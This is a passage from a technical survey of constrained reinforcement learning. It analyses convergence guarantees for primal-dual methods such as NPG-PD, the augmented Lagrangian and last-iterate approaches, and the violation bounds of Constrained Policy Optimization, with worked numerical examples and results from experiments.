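Unlike some proofs for ordinary gradient ascent, a proof for the primal-dual method cannot show that the policy improves at every update. Each policy step improves R − λC at the current λ, but it may lower the reward or raise the cost, and the next step uses a different λ. Ding and colleagues therefore bound the regret, which is the total shortfall against a fixed comparison. For the policy, this comparison is π*.

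The first part of the proof tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π* to the current policy, a measure of how different their action probabilities are. The multiplicative rule links the change in this divergence to the amount by which π* beats the current policy on the Lagrangian. If the first policy picks uniformly among n actions, the divergence starts at no more than ln n, so the total reduction over the whole run cannot exceed ln n. A correction term remains, but the guaranteed improvement in R − λC at each step pays for it, apart from a charge for the movement of λ between steps. The result is

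(1/T) Σₜ [ R(π*) − R(πₜ) + λₜ (C(πₜ) − C(π*)) ] ≤ ln n/(αT) + 1/((1−γ)²T) + 2η/(1−γ)³.

To reach the reward bound, the proof must remove the terms with λₜ. If their sum were very negative, low costs could offset a large loss of reward. The multiplier update prevents this. Starting from λ = 0, the final squared multiplier is at most 2η Σₜ λₜ (C(πₜ) − b) plus η²T/(1−γ)². Since a square cannot be negative, the average of λₜ (C(πₜ) − b) is at least −η/(2(1−γ)²). Because π* is feasible, the same lower bound holds with C(π*) in place of b, and the reward bound follows.

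The bound on violation needs a second regret argument, this time comparing the multipliers λₜ with a fixed multiplier λ. Adding it to the first inequality replaces every λₜ with λ and gives

average optimality gap + λ × average excess cost ≤ error terms of order 1/√T.

If the average cost is over the limit, the proof sets λ to 2/((1−γ)ξ), which is at least twice λ*. The average policy may well get more reward than π* by breaking the limit, but by the duality argument it gains at most λ* per unit of violation. This gain can offset at most half of the penalty, and the other half must be small. The duality argument needs a single policy whose reward and cost equal the averages, which exists because the set of occupancy measures is convex.

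### How many updates the bound allows for

With γ = 0.99, an error of one percent of the maximum total is 1. The reward bound becomes 70,000/√T, which reaches 1 at T = 4.9 billion. For the violation, a slack of 1 gives 60,000/√T and 3.6 billion updates, and a slack of 0.1 gives about 42 billion. (The term 4ξ seems to penalise a large slack, but a policy with slack 10 also satisfies the Slater condition with ξ = 1, so the user can choose the smaller value.)

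A deep reinforcement learning run that collects ten million steps and updates after every 20,000 makes 500 updates. At T = 500, the theorem bounds the average gap by about 3,100, but the gap can never exceed 100. The bound falls below 100, and so becomes informative, only when T exceeds 490,000.

NPG-PD may not need billions of updates on a typical problem. The theorem has to cover every tabular CMDP with that discount factor, including the hardest, and its proof adds up worst cases that need not occur together. Four of the seven units in the constant come from assuming that the multiplier moves by the largest possible amount at every update. The 2020 version of the theorem, with half the multiplier step, has a constant of 4 instead of 7, which reduces 4.9 billion updates to 1.6 billion. The theorem gives no assurance about a run of a few hundred updates, so the evidence that such a run has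 good average reward and cost has to come from measurements.

### Why the averages converge while the policies circle

The two-action problem shows what the averaging hides. Let θ be the log-odds of the risky action, so that p = e^θ/(1+e^θ), and let both step sizes be equal and very small. NPG-PD then follows the differential equations

θ′ = 1 − λ  and  λ′ = p − 0.25.

Consider the quantity

H = ln(1+e^θ) − 0.25θ + (λ−1)²/2.

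The derivative of ln(1+e^θ) is p, so H changes at the rate (p − 0.25)θ′ + (λ−1)λ′. Substituting the two equations gives (p − 0.25)(1−λ) + (λ−1)(p − 0.25) = 0, so H stays constant during a run. H has its minimum at the solution, p = 0.25 and λ = 1, and its level curves are closed loops around that point. A run that starts away from the solution therefore circles it forever.

Starting at the optimal policy does not prevent cycling if the multiplier starts at the wrong value. With p = 0.25 and λ = 0, cost carries no penalty, so the policy shifts toward the risky action until it plays it 73% of the time. By then λ has reached 1 and is still rising, because the cost is far above the limit. λ peaks at 2, and p falls to 1.5% before λ returns to 0. At that point p is 0.25 again and the cycle repeats.

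Over one full loop, λ returns to its starting value, so p − 0.25 averages to zero. Likewise, θ returns to its starting value, so λ averages to 1. If the run stops partway through a loop after time t, the average of p differs from 0.25 by the net change in λ divided by t, which is at most 2/t. The average converges because λ stays within fixed bounds, even if the individual policies do not improve.

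The finite size of real updates makes this slightly worse. H is convex and each update moves along a tangent to its level curve, so the update ends on a higher level curve unless the run is already at the solution. The run therefore spirals outwards until clipping λ at 0 pushes it back.

The step sizes in the theorem produce an extreme version of this. For T = 10,000 they are α = 1.39 and η = 0.02, so the policy reacts far faster than the multiplier. Starting from even odds and λ = 0, the policy plays risky almost always for about 130 updates, then safe almost always for about 400, and keeps alternating. Whether the last policy is "always risky" or "always safe" depends on where in the cycle the run ends. The average policy still has an excess cost of at most about 0.01, compared with the theorem's bound of 0.09. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that primal-dual methods commonly oscillate,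 and leave the problem to future work.

### From exact gradients to trial runs

An agent that does not know its environment has to estimate the advantages and costs. The sample-based version of NPG-PD ends each trial run with probability 1−γ after every step. The agent therefore reaches step k with probability γ^k, which makes the undiscounted sum of its rewards an unbiased estimate of the discounted return. Each update fits the natural gradient by regression on K such samples, with an error of order 1/√K. Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes about 1/ε² samples in each of about 1/ε² updates, or 1/ε⁴ in total. The 2020 analysis required 1/ε⁶ for general policies.

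Small errors in a learned critic can loosen the bound substantially. *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) derives a bound like the first inequality of the proof above, with an added term equal to the average error in the advantages times (4−2γ)/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99 that factor is 20,200, so an average error of 0.001 could add about 20 to the bound, while the largest possible reward total is 100.

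Mondal and Aggarwal, in *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024), reduced the number of samples needed to the order of 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. They did this by separating two kinds of error in the estimated natural gradient: random noise, which largely cancels over many updates, and bias, which pushes every update in the same direction. Earlier analyses counted both in full and so needed about 1/ε² samples per update to suppress the noise. Mondal and Aggarwal prove that only the bias counts in full, because the noise is multiplied by the policy's small step size.

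They then fit the gradient with accelerated stochastic gradient descent, which uses momentum from earlier steps and averages the second half of its results. The expected results match those of a noise-free version of the algorithm, so the bias shrinks exponentially with the number of fitting steps. Each update therefore requires only on the order of ln(1/ε) steps. Reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many samples in total, compared with ten thousand times as many for NPG-PD.

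This sample complexity matches the lower bound for any algorithm in its dependence on ε, but not in its dependence on the horizon. It grows as 1/(1−γ)⁷, while the lower bound grows as 1/(1−γ)⁵, a factor of 10,000 apart at γ = 0.99. If the policy cannot represent every behaviour, an approximation error remains however many samples the agent collects.

The faster rate assumes that the policy class's Fisher matrix stays a fixed distance from singular for all parameters, so that every direction in parameter space noticeably affects the agent's behaviour. Ding and colleagues use a similar assumption for their 1/ε⁴ result with general policies, and note that tabular softmax policies may not satisfy it. In the two-action problem with log-odds θ, the Fisher information is p(1−p), which is 0.19 at the optimum and 0.015 at the cautious end of the loop described above. It tends to zero as the policy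 becomes deterministic. The method also returns the whole series of policies, and its theorem bounds their average.

### Step sizes that depend on the multiplier

A larger multiplier makes the Lagrangian steeper, so a learning rate that suits a small multiplier may be too large for a bigger one. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the policy-gradient method PPO. On a simulated driving task, a learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 when the multiplier was fixed at 1, but 0.0003 worked better when it was fixed at 5.

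They measure steepness by how fast the gradient of the Lagrangian can change. This rate is at most L_R + λL_C, where L_R and L_C are the bounds for the reward and cost gradients. One of their two rules makes the policy's step size inversely proportional to this sum, and the other makes it inversely proportional to the sum's square. Under their theorems, the long-run average cost meets the limit, and the average reward is optimal up to the error in each policy update and a term proportional to the multiplier's step size.

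The analysis assumes that the Lagrangian has a single, well-curved optimum for every multiplier (strong convexity, when the problem is written as a minimisation). Chen and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning generally lacks this property, but suggest that it may hold near a local optimum. Even that fails in the two-action problem, where the Lagrangian at λ = 1 is flat. The version they tested also departs from the theory by replacing the usual multiplier update with a PID controller, because multipliers often overshoot and oscillate. The controller adjusts the multiplier using the current violation, its accumulated total and its latest change.

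In four simulated tasks with five runs each, the adaptive rules beat every constant learning rate on two tasks and roughly matched the best one on the other two. On the driving task, Chen and colleagues also scaled the learning rates by eight factors between 0.2 and 4. The average return varied less across these settings with the adaptive rules, with a standard deviation of about 15, compared with 41 for constant rates. The average cost varied slightly less, with standard deviations of about 4.0 for the inverse rule and 3.4 for the inverse-square rule, compared with 4.2 for constant rates. But the adaptive rules did not meet the cost limit more often. The mean cost exceeded the limit of 10 in three of the eight settings for both constant rates and the inverse-square rule, and in four for the inverse rule.

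## Guarantees for the final policy

In NPG-PD, the natural policy gradient primal-dual method of the previous section, the policies oscillate around the solution while their average approaches it. Researchers have to damp or avoid these oscillations to guarantee anything about the last policy. They have done so by rewarding randomness in the policy, penalising large multipliers, extrapolating the gradient, or penalising the squared constraint violation.

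### Four ways to damp the oscillation

An entropy bonus adds τ times the policy's discounted entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the Lagrangian. In the two-action problem with a limit of 0.25, every policy maximised the Lagrangian at λ = 1. With the bonus, each λ has exactly one maximiser, which plays risky with log-odds θ = (1−λ)/τ. The optimal policy, p = 0.25, has log-odds −ln 3, so it is the only maximiser at λ = 1 + τ ln 3, which is 1.11 for τ = 0.1.

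The bonus also changes the motion. The policy now follows θ′ = 1 − λ − τθ, while the multiplier still follows λ′ = p − 0.25. Take the quantity H from the previous section, which stayed constant along each loop, and measure the multiplier's distance from 1 + τ ln 3 instead of from 1. Then

H′ = −τ (p − 0.25)(θ + ln 3).

The two brackets always have the same sign, so H falls and the loop becomes an inward spiral. Near the solution, each turn roughly halves the distance to it when τ = 0.1, but removes only about 7% when τ = 0.01.

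A large τ therefore speeds up convergence but can also bias the result. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2021) shows that the feasible policy that is best when the bonus is counted earns at most τ ln n/(1−γ) less reward than π*, where n is the number of actions. With two actions, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, this bound is 6.9 out of a maximum reward of 100. The two-action problem has no such bias, but only because the limit alone determines p.

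Adding a quadratic penalty on the multiplier, (μ/2)λ², to the function that the multiplier minimises gives λ′ = p − 0.25 − μλ. This also makes the loops shrink, but it shifts the solution. With the penalty alone, the two-action run settles at p = 0.25 + μ. More generally, the final policy exceeds the limit by μλ, so the user has to make μ small or tighten the limit in advance.

Optimistic gradient methods do not change the objective. An ordinary update moves along the tangent of the loop and so ends slightly outside it. An optimistic method takes a trial step, returns to where it started, and then moves along the gradient computed at the trial point. Because the loop curves, this direction points slightly inwards. If one step covers a tenth of a radian near the solution, an ordinary update increases the distance from the solution by about 0.5%, while an optimistic one reduces it by about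 the same amount.

In a primal-dual method, the multiplier rises only gradually after the cost exceeds the limit, so the policy overshoots before the multiplier is large enough to correct it. The augmented Lagrangian method removes this delay by adding a penalty on the squared excess, with weight κ. The effective multiplier is then max(0, λ + κ(C(π) − b)), which depends on the current policy. At λ = 1 in the two-action problem, it is above 1 if p exceeds 0.25 and below 1 if p is smaller, so p = 0.25 is the only maximiser and there is no bias.

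### Dual descent

Ying and colleagues avoid the circling by nearly solving for the policy before each change in the multiplier. Their outer loop updates λ to reduce the dual function, and an inner loop runs natural policy gradient with the entropy bonus to approximate the best policy for the current λ. The inner loop converges quickly because its error shrinks by a constant factor with each update.

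Without the bonus, the dual function of the two-action problem has a kink at λ = 1. With it, the function becomes

D_τ(λ) = τ ln(1 + e^((1−λ)/τ)) + 0.25λ,

a smooth curve whose slope is 0.25 minus the current policy's cost. The outer loop can therefore use Nesterov acceleration, which adds momentum to gradient descent. After T outer updates the dual value is within order 1/T² of its minimum. The error in the policy is of the order of the square root, 1/T.

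This rate applies to the problem with the bonus. To solve the original problem to accuracy ε, τ must shrink in proportion to ε, which makes the policy very sensitive to λ. At τ = 0.1, raising λ from 1.11 to 1.21 lowers p from 25% to about 11%. At τ = 0.01, an increase of 0.01 has the same effect. Ying and colleagues' method takes 1/ε² updates, up to logarithmic factors. With a single constraint, they can instead find λ by bisection, searching higher values if the policy violates the constraint and lower values otherwise, which takes only on the order of log²(1/ε) updates.

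*Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to several constraints. Its method keeps a region that contains the best multipliers, solves the inner problem at a central point, and uses the measured excess costs to cut away part of the region. It needs on the order of log²(1/ε) updates multiplied by the number of constraints, compared with 1/ε for the earlier accelerated method in *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021).

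However, the bound also contains the factor 1/ζ, where ζ is a numerical constant of the cutting procedure. The theory requires ζ to be about 10⁻⁷, though Gladin and colleagues report that about 0.1 usually works. They estimate that the theoretical advantage starts when ε is below roughly ζ/(1−γ)², which is 0.001 for ζ = 10⁻⁷ and γ = 0.99.

In dual descent, the "last iterate" is the policy produced by running the inner loop once more at the final multiplier. It is a single deployable policy, but the method has to solve a full reinforcement learning problem for each multiplier value it uses.

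### Updating the policy and multiplier together

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to prove a convergence rate for the last policy of methods without nested loops. It presents two such methods, one regularised and one optimistic.

The regularised method, RPG-PD, combines the entropy bonus with the multiplier penalty, gives both the same weight τ, and uses one step size η for both updates. It also keeps every action's probability above a small minimum. The proof uses a distance measure that behaves like a squared distance to the regularised solution. This measure shrinks by a factor of e^(−ητ) per update until it reaches a floor of order η/τ. Setting τ to order ε² and η to order ε⁴ gives a floor of order ε² and brings the final policy's error below ε in about 1/(ητ), or 1/ε⁶, updates.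 Tightening the limit slightly also removes the violation entirely after enough updates.

The optimistic method, OPG-PD, needs only on the order of log²(1/ε) updates, but the constant factor may be enormous. The proof assumes that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often and that every state has a positive starting probability. The rate also depends on an unspecified constant of the problem. If that constant is 1, then with γ = 0.9, four actions, 20 equally likely starting states and a slack of 1, the guaranteed reduction in error per update is less than one part in 10²¹.

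In a small experiment, OPG-PD did far better than that, converging almost without oscillation and reaching the highest reward of the four methods tested. RPG-PD oscillated at first and settled at a slightly lower reward, as expected from its entropy bias, and the last policy of NPG-PD violated the constraint. But Ding and colleagues used step sizes of up to 0.2 for OPG-PD, while the theorem allows at most 0.125 for any problem with two or more actions, so the theorem does not cover the fast convergence in the experiment.

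*ReLOAD*, which Moskovitz and colleagues published the same year, also uses optimistic gradients. Its theorem guarantees that the last iterate converges but gives no rate, and it covers a version that works with visit counts for every state and action. Lu and colleagues also list a 2024 method by Montenegro and colleagues that regularises only the multiplier. It needs 1/ε² updates in the tabular case, again with constants that may be unbounded.

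### The augmented Lagrangian method

In May 2026, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, applied a classic tool of constrained optimisation to the problem. With one constraint, their objective is

L_κ(π, λ) = R(π) − (κ/2) [C(π) − b + λ/κ]₊² + λ²/(2κ).

In each round the algorithm finds a policy that nearly maximises L_κ for the current λ, and then updates

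λ ← λ + (κ/2) max(C(π) − b, −λ/κ).

The multiplier rises by κ/2 times any excess cost. When the policy is far below the limit, the multiplier falls by at most half, which prevents it from swinging to zero and back.

Suppose κ = 10 in the two-action problem and λ starts at 0. The policy that maximises L_κ plays risky 35% of the time. The multiplier rises to 0.5, and the next policy plays risky 30% of the time. The multiplier then rises to 0.75, and the probability falls to 27.5%. The excess halves in every round, and the policy never overshoots.

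The main theorem requires the policy in round t to come within order 1/t² of the maximum. If it does, the last policy after T rounds has an optimality gap and a constraint violation of at most order 1/√T. The proof rewrites L_κ as a concave function of visit counts and applies the standard analysis for linear constraints. The guarantee carries over to the single policy that has those counts.

Maximising L_κ is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning because the weight on cost, and therefore the reward, changes with the policy. For tabular policies, Lu and colleagues use projected Q-ascent, which adds a multiple of the estimated action values to the action probabilities and then projects the result onto valid probabilities. They prove that its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates. Round t therefore takes on the order of t² updates, and T rounds take on the order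 of T³. With T of order 1/ε², the total is on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates.

This result needs the coverage assumption, which says that the agent has some chance of starting in every state. The bound on the number of updates per round grows as 1/ρ_min², where ρ_min is the smallest starting probability of any state. A uniform start over 1,000 states contributes a factor of a million. For a robot that always starts at its charging dock, the bound is infinite because every other state has a starting probability of zero.

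### Tracking a moving target

The same four researchers removed the coverage assumption in October 2026, in the paper on last-iterate convergence that earlier sections have cited. Their method combines the entropy bonus with the multiplier penalty. Each round takes K natural-gradient steps on the regularised Lagrangian, starting from the previous round's policy, and then updates

λ ← (1 − ημ)λ + η(C(π) − b), clipped to a bounded range.

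After the last round, the algorithm keeps λ fixed and runs more policy updates, whose number grows with ln(1/ε). The guarantee applies to the policy these updates produce.

Earlier proofs needed coverage to show that the dual function is smooth. Ying and colleagues' bound on how fast its slope can change is inversely proportional to the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. If some policy never visits a state, the bound is infinite. Lu and colleagues instead bound the change in the policy directly. If the multiplier changes by x, the log-probability of every action under the regularised optimum changes by at most 2x/(τ(1−γ)), even in states the agent never reaches. The dual function is therefore smooth with a constant of 1/(τ(1−γ)³) per constraint, wherever the agent starts.

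With full inner loops, this takes 1/ε⁴ updates without the multiplier penalty and 1/ε² with it. The 1/ε² rate matches that of Ying and colleagues, without acceleration or coverage. More surprisingly, a single policy update per round (K = 1) also suffices.

The proof treats the best policy for the current multiplier as a target. Every change in λ moves the target a little, and every policy update moves the policy towards it. Let Φ measure how far the policy is from the target. With one constraint and K = 1,

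Φₜ₊₁ ≤ ((1+γ)/2) × (Φₜ + 2|λₜ₊₁ − λₜ|/(1−γ)²).

At γ = 0.99 the first factor is 0.995, so the bound on an old error takes about 138 updates to halve. If the multiplier changes by the same amount at every update, the bound on Φ levels off at about four million times that amount. The multiplier therefore has to change very slowly for the guarantee to be useful.

The rate follows from how this error spreads. Let τ and μ both be of order ε. A multiplier step size η causes a tracking error of order η and an error of order η/τ in the dual gradient. The penalty μ makes old gradient errors fade, which limits the error in λ to order η/(τμ). The policy's sensitivity to λ contributes another factor of 1/τ, so the final error is of order η/ε³. To keep this below ε, η must be of order ε⁴, and the multiplier then needs about 1/(ημ) updates, which is of order 1/ε⁵.

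Lu and colleagues improve the rate by starting close to the target. There, each natural-gradient step roughly squares the error instead of shrinking it by a fixed factor. If L is the largest error in any log-probability, then for K = 1

Lₜ₊₁ ≤ (γ/(1−γ)) × (2|λₜ₊₁ − λₜ|/(τ(1−γ)) + Lₜ)².

At γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 99, so this bound shrinks only when L is below about 0.01. The algorithm brings L into this range by first running on the order of ln(1/ε) policy updates with the multiplier fixed at its initial value. The remaining tracking error is of order (η/τ)². This allows a larger η, of order ε^2.5, which reduces the total to 1/ε^3.5 updates.

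Each further inner step squares the error again, and the general rate is 1/ε^(2+3/2^K). The exponent is 2.75 for K = 2 and 2.375 for K = 3, so a few inner steps recover most of the benefit of a full inner loop.

The table compares these rates for tabular policies, counted in exact gradient evaluations and leaving out constants and, for the polynomial rates, logarithmic factors.

| Method | Constraints | Rate | Coverage assumption | Nested loops |
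|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, accelerated | several | 1/ε² | yes | yes |
| Ying and colleagues, bisection | one | log²(1/ε) | yes | yes |
| Gladin and colleagues | several | log²(1/ε) | disputed | yes |
| Ding and colleagues, RPG-PD | one | 1/ε⁶ | disputed | no |
| Ding and colleagues, OPG-PD | one | log²(1/ε) | yes | no |
| *ReLOAD* | several | not given | no | no |
| Montenegro and colleagues, 2024 | several | 1/ε² | yes | no |
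| Lu and colleagues, May 2026 | several | 1/ε⁶ | yes | yes |
| Lu and colleagues, October 2026, full inner loop | several | 1/ε² | no | yes |
| The same, K = 1 | several | 1/ε⁵ | no | no |
| The same, K = 1 and a good start | several | 1/ε^3.5 | no | no |
| The same, fixed K and a good start | several | 1/ε^(2+3/2^K) | no | K steps |

In the two disputed entries, the October paper lists a coverage assumption, but the original papers state different assumptions. Gladin and colleagues assume uniform ergodicity, which means the agent's state soon stops depending on where it started. Ding and colleagues state the RPG-PD result under the Slater condition alone. They also write that their theory extends to several constraints, whereas the October paper lists it as covering only one.

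Halving the error multiplies the number of updates by 64 at a rate of 1/ε⁶, by 32 at 1/ε⁵ and by about 11 at 1/ε^3.5. Under NPG-PD's guarantee for the average policy, it multiplies them by only four, so a guarantee for the final policy without nested loops still requires more updates in theory. The 1/ε^3.5 rate also extends to log-linear policies, provided their features represent the action values almost exactly.

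In the October paper's tabular experiment, the K = 1 method, which started with 50 extra policy updates, converged faster than five earlier methods and did not oscillate. Lu and colleagues tuned every method by grid search. They leave large control tasks to future work, so the method's performance with neural networks is still unknown.

### The augmented Lagrangian with neural networks

The May paper does include such tests. Lu and colleagues ran the augmented Lagrangian method on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated control problems. The agent has to make a simulated body run while keeping costs related to its speed within a limit of 25. One version of the method updates the policy with PPO, and the other uses SPMA (softmax policy mirror ascent), a newer policy-gradient method. The baselines were PPO-Lagrangian and Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization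 (CPO). Every method used ten million samples per run and five random seeds.

| Task | Result | SPMA version | PPO version | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Return | 3,202 ± 79 | 3,043 ± 161 | 3,224 ± 52 | 3,011 ± 124 |
| | Cost minus limit | −2.7 ± 5.7 | 2.4 ± 5.5 | −5.0 ± 2.5 | −11.3 ± 5.1 |
| | Worst case | 7.2 | 12.7 | −2.3 | −4.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Return | 2,933 ± 70 | 2,934 ± 21 | 3,010 ± 37 | 2,686 ± 419 |
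| | Cost minus limit | −0.7 ± 3.3 | −7.1 ± 1.9 | −7.7 ± 3.3 | 6.2 ± 31.4 |
| | Worst case | 1.9 | −3.8 | −3.2 | 68.6 |
| Hopper | Return | 1,687 ± 8 | 1,644 ± 45 | 1,675 ± 43 | 1,683 ± 41 |
| | Cost minus limit | −6.1 ± 2.3 | −9.9 ± 2.9 | −6.6 ± 9.1 | 3.9 ± 23.1 |
| | Worst case | −2.7 | −2.9 | 7.7 | 50.1 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the SPMA version satisfies the constraint most consistently. The results support this on Hopper but not on the other two tasks, where PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit even in its worst case and the SPMA version did not. PPO-Lagrangian also had the highest average return on both of those tasks, though the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The CPO results are harder to interpret because the paper lists a single setting for each CPO hyperparameter but a grid of settings for the other methods. The augmented Lagrangian method looks competitive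 with PPO-Lagrangian, but not clearly better.

The theorem only partly covers these experiments. Its analysis of the outer loop holds for any solver that comes close enough to the global maximum of L_κ in every round, but nobody has proved that PPO or SPMA does this with a neural network. In the proof, the number of policy updates can grow with each round, whereas the experiments used ten in every round. The agent also used estimated costs and advantages.

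The multiplier's step size also differs. The theorem requires it to be κ/2, but Lu and colleagues tuned it separately by grid search in the experiments. The SPMA version was more sensitive to this setting than the PPO version, so the results depend partly on a choice that the theorem does not allow.

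## Trust-region updates that bound the violation at every step

Primal-dual methods correct a violation only after it has happened. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), introduced in 2017, is more cautious. It predicts the cost of a new policy before running it and takes only steps small enough for the prediction to be reliable. Achiam and colleagues, who introduced CPO, proved a bound on the violation after every update, and it applies to neural networks as well as to tabular policies. But at the settings they used in their experiments, the bound is far too loose to guarantee anything.

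### Predicting a new policy's cost from old data

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, developed the idea for problems without constraints. They start from an exact formula for the difference between two policies, which works for cost as well as for reward. The cost advantage A_C(s,a) is an action's advantage under the current policy π counted in cost alone, so a positive value means extra cost. The share of its discounted time that π spends in state s is d_π(s). For any other policy π′,

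C(π′) − C(π) = (1/(1−γ)) × average of A_C(s,a), with s drawn from d_π′ and a from π′.

The proof follows a trajectory of π′ and uses V(s), the expected discounted cost of following π from state s. At each step t, c(sₜ,aₜ) + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) equals A_C(sₜ,aₜ) on average. In the discounted sum of these terms over the trajectory, every V term cancels except −V(s₀), so the expected sum is the expected discounted cost of π′ minus that of π.

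The formula needs states that π′ would visit, and the agent has not run π′ yet. Kakade and Langford therefore use the states that π visited. For cost, this gives the prediction

Ĉ(π′) = C(π) + (1/(1−γ)) × average of A_C(s,a), with s drawn from d_π and a from π′,

which is called a surrogate. The agent can estimate it by reweighting the actions in its existing data.

The surrogate can be wrong, as the earlier two-room example shows. The agent must press a button in the first room to reach the second, where pressing another button incurs a cost of 1. If the current policy never presses either button, its cost is 0, and the surrogate predicts 0 for every other policy too. This is because changing only the first choice adds no cost, and changing only the second has no effect, since the agent never reaches that room. But a policy that always presses both buttons has a cost of γ. If the new policy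 presses each button with probability 0.1, the prediction is off by only 0.01γ.

Kakade and Langford limit how much each update changes the policy by mixing the old policy with a proposed one. At each time step, the new policy follows the proposed policy with probability w and the old policy otherwise. For small w, the predicted gain grows in proportion to w, but the worst-case error in that prediction grows only in proportion to w². A small enough w therefore guarantees an improvement if the proposed policy has a positive average advantage. But this w can be tiny. If rewards are scaled so that the largest possible total is 1, γ is 0.99 and the average advantage is 0.1, then w is 0.00025, so the new policy follows the proposed one in about one time step out of 4,000.

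### How wrong the prediction can be

Achiam and colleagues bounded the error for any two policies, which avoids having to store a growing mixture of neural networks. Subtracting the surrogate from the exact formula leaves

C(π′) − Ĉ(π′) = (1/(1−γ)) Σₛ (d_π′(s) − d_π(s)) Ā(s),

where Ā(s) is the average of A_C(s,a) over the actions that π′ picks in s. If ε_C is the largest absolute value of Ā(s) in any state, the error is at most ε_C/(1−γ) times the total change in the state shares, Σₛ |d_π′(s) − d_π(s)|.

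The total change in the state shares is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average change in the policy. The policy change in each state is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities, and the average is over the states that π visits. The bound grows with the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), because a different action at one step can alter every later state.

CPO measures the change in the policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over states. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, an average divergence of at most δ implies an average change of at most √(δ/2). Putting the steps together gives

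C(π′) ≤ Ĉ(π′) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1−γ)².

At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost Ĉ(π′) is at most b and whose average divergence from the current policy is at most δ. The policies within this divergence form the trust region. The new policy can then exceed the cost limit b by at most √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1−γ)².

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in their experiments. These values permit an excess of about 5,600 times ε_C, while the cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. In some of the tasks a step costs at most 1, so the discounted total cannot exceed 200, and the bound is informative for those tasks only if ε_C is below about 0.03. Limiting the excess to 1 when ε_C is 1 would require a δ of about 3×10⁻¹⁰. Each update could then change the action probabilities by only about 0.001 percentage points on average, compared with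 7 points at δ = 0.01.

ε_C may be small in practice, because the cost advantages average to zero under π and Ā(s) is therefore small wherever π′ is close to π. Suppose an update moves 7 percentage points of probability between actions in every state, and the eventual costs of the best and worst actions in a state differ by 1. Then ε_C is at most 0.07 and the permitted excess is about 400, which is still twice the largest possible total cost. The trust region also limits only the average change across states, so the policy may change completely in a rarely visited state.

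### From the guaranteed update to the code

Achiam and colleagues first derived an update that never violates the limit. It subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward and adds one to the predicted cost, both proportional to the square root of the divergence. If the starting policy is feasible, keeping the current policy is always an option, so every new policy meets the limit and earns at least as much reward as the last. But the penalties are so large when γ is close to 1 that the steps might be very small. The algorithm they implemented differs from this update in seven ways.

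| Change | What the code does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Trust region instead of penalties | Allows any step with a divergence of up to δ | Certain feasibility, leaving only the loose bound above |
| Simplified formulas | Treats predicted reward and cost as linear in the parameters, and the divergence as quadratic | The solution may break the predicted limit or leave the trust region |
| Estimates | Computes gradients, curvature and current cost from batches of 50,000 or 100,000 samples, with learned critics | The bound has no term for sampling error or critic error |
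| Conjugate gradients | Approximates the product of the inverse curvature matrix and the gradients | The exact direction of the step |
| Line search | Shortens the step until the estimated limits hold | Some progress |
| Recovery step | Lowers the cost and ignores the reward when no allowed step meets the simplified limit | Reward, and the bound relative to b for that update |
| Cost shaping | Adds the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost | Some reward, because the agent solves a stricter problem |

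After the simplification, the update has the form

θ ← θ + z F⁻¹(∇R − λ∇C),

where F is the Fisher information matrix and z sets the length of the step. This is the same direction as in NPG-PD, but CPO doesn't carry its multiplier over from one update to the next. It computes λ from scratch each time, choosing it so that the simplified cost meets the limit. With one constraint there is an explicit formula for both λ and z.

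The line search restores much of the guarantee that the simplification loses. The violation bound holds for any policy in the trust region with Ĉ(π′) ≤ b and a small enough divergence, even if it isn't the best one there. The bound therefore applies to a shortened step that passes both checks, apart from errors in the estimates.

A recovery step has a weaker guarantee, because the bound limits how far the new policy's cost can exceed the old policy's cost, not how far it can exceed the cost limit. The number of recovery steps the agent may need is also unbounded. C-TRPO, a 2025 method by Milosevic and colleagues, instead changes the measure of distance between policies. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that CPO intersects an ordinary trust region with the set of safe policies, while C-TRPO's trust region contains only safe policies by construction.

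In the higher-dimensional tasks, Achiam and colleagues also had to adjust the estimated cost advantages by hand, giving less weight to costs far in the future than an unbiased estimate would. Without this change, the algorithm substantially overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps.

### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of simulated task. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle, but every step outside a strip much narrower than the circle counts 1 toward the constraint. In Gather, the agent earns 10 for each apple it collects, and each bomb it collects counts 1 toward the constraint. They used a point mass and a four-legged "ant" in both tasks, and a simple humanoid only in Circle. The policies were neural networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

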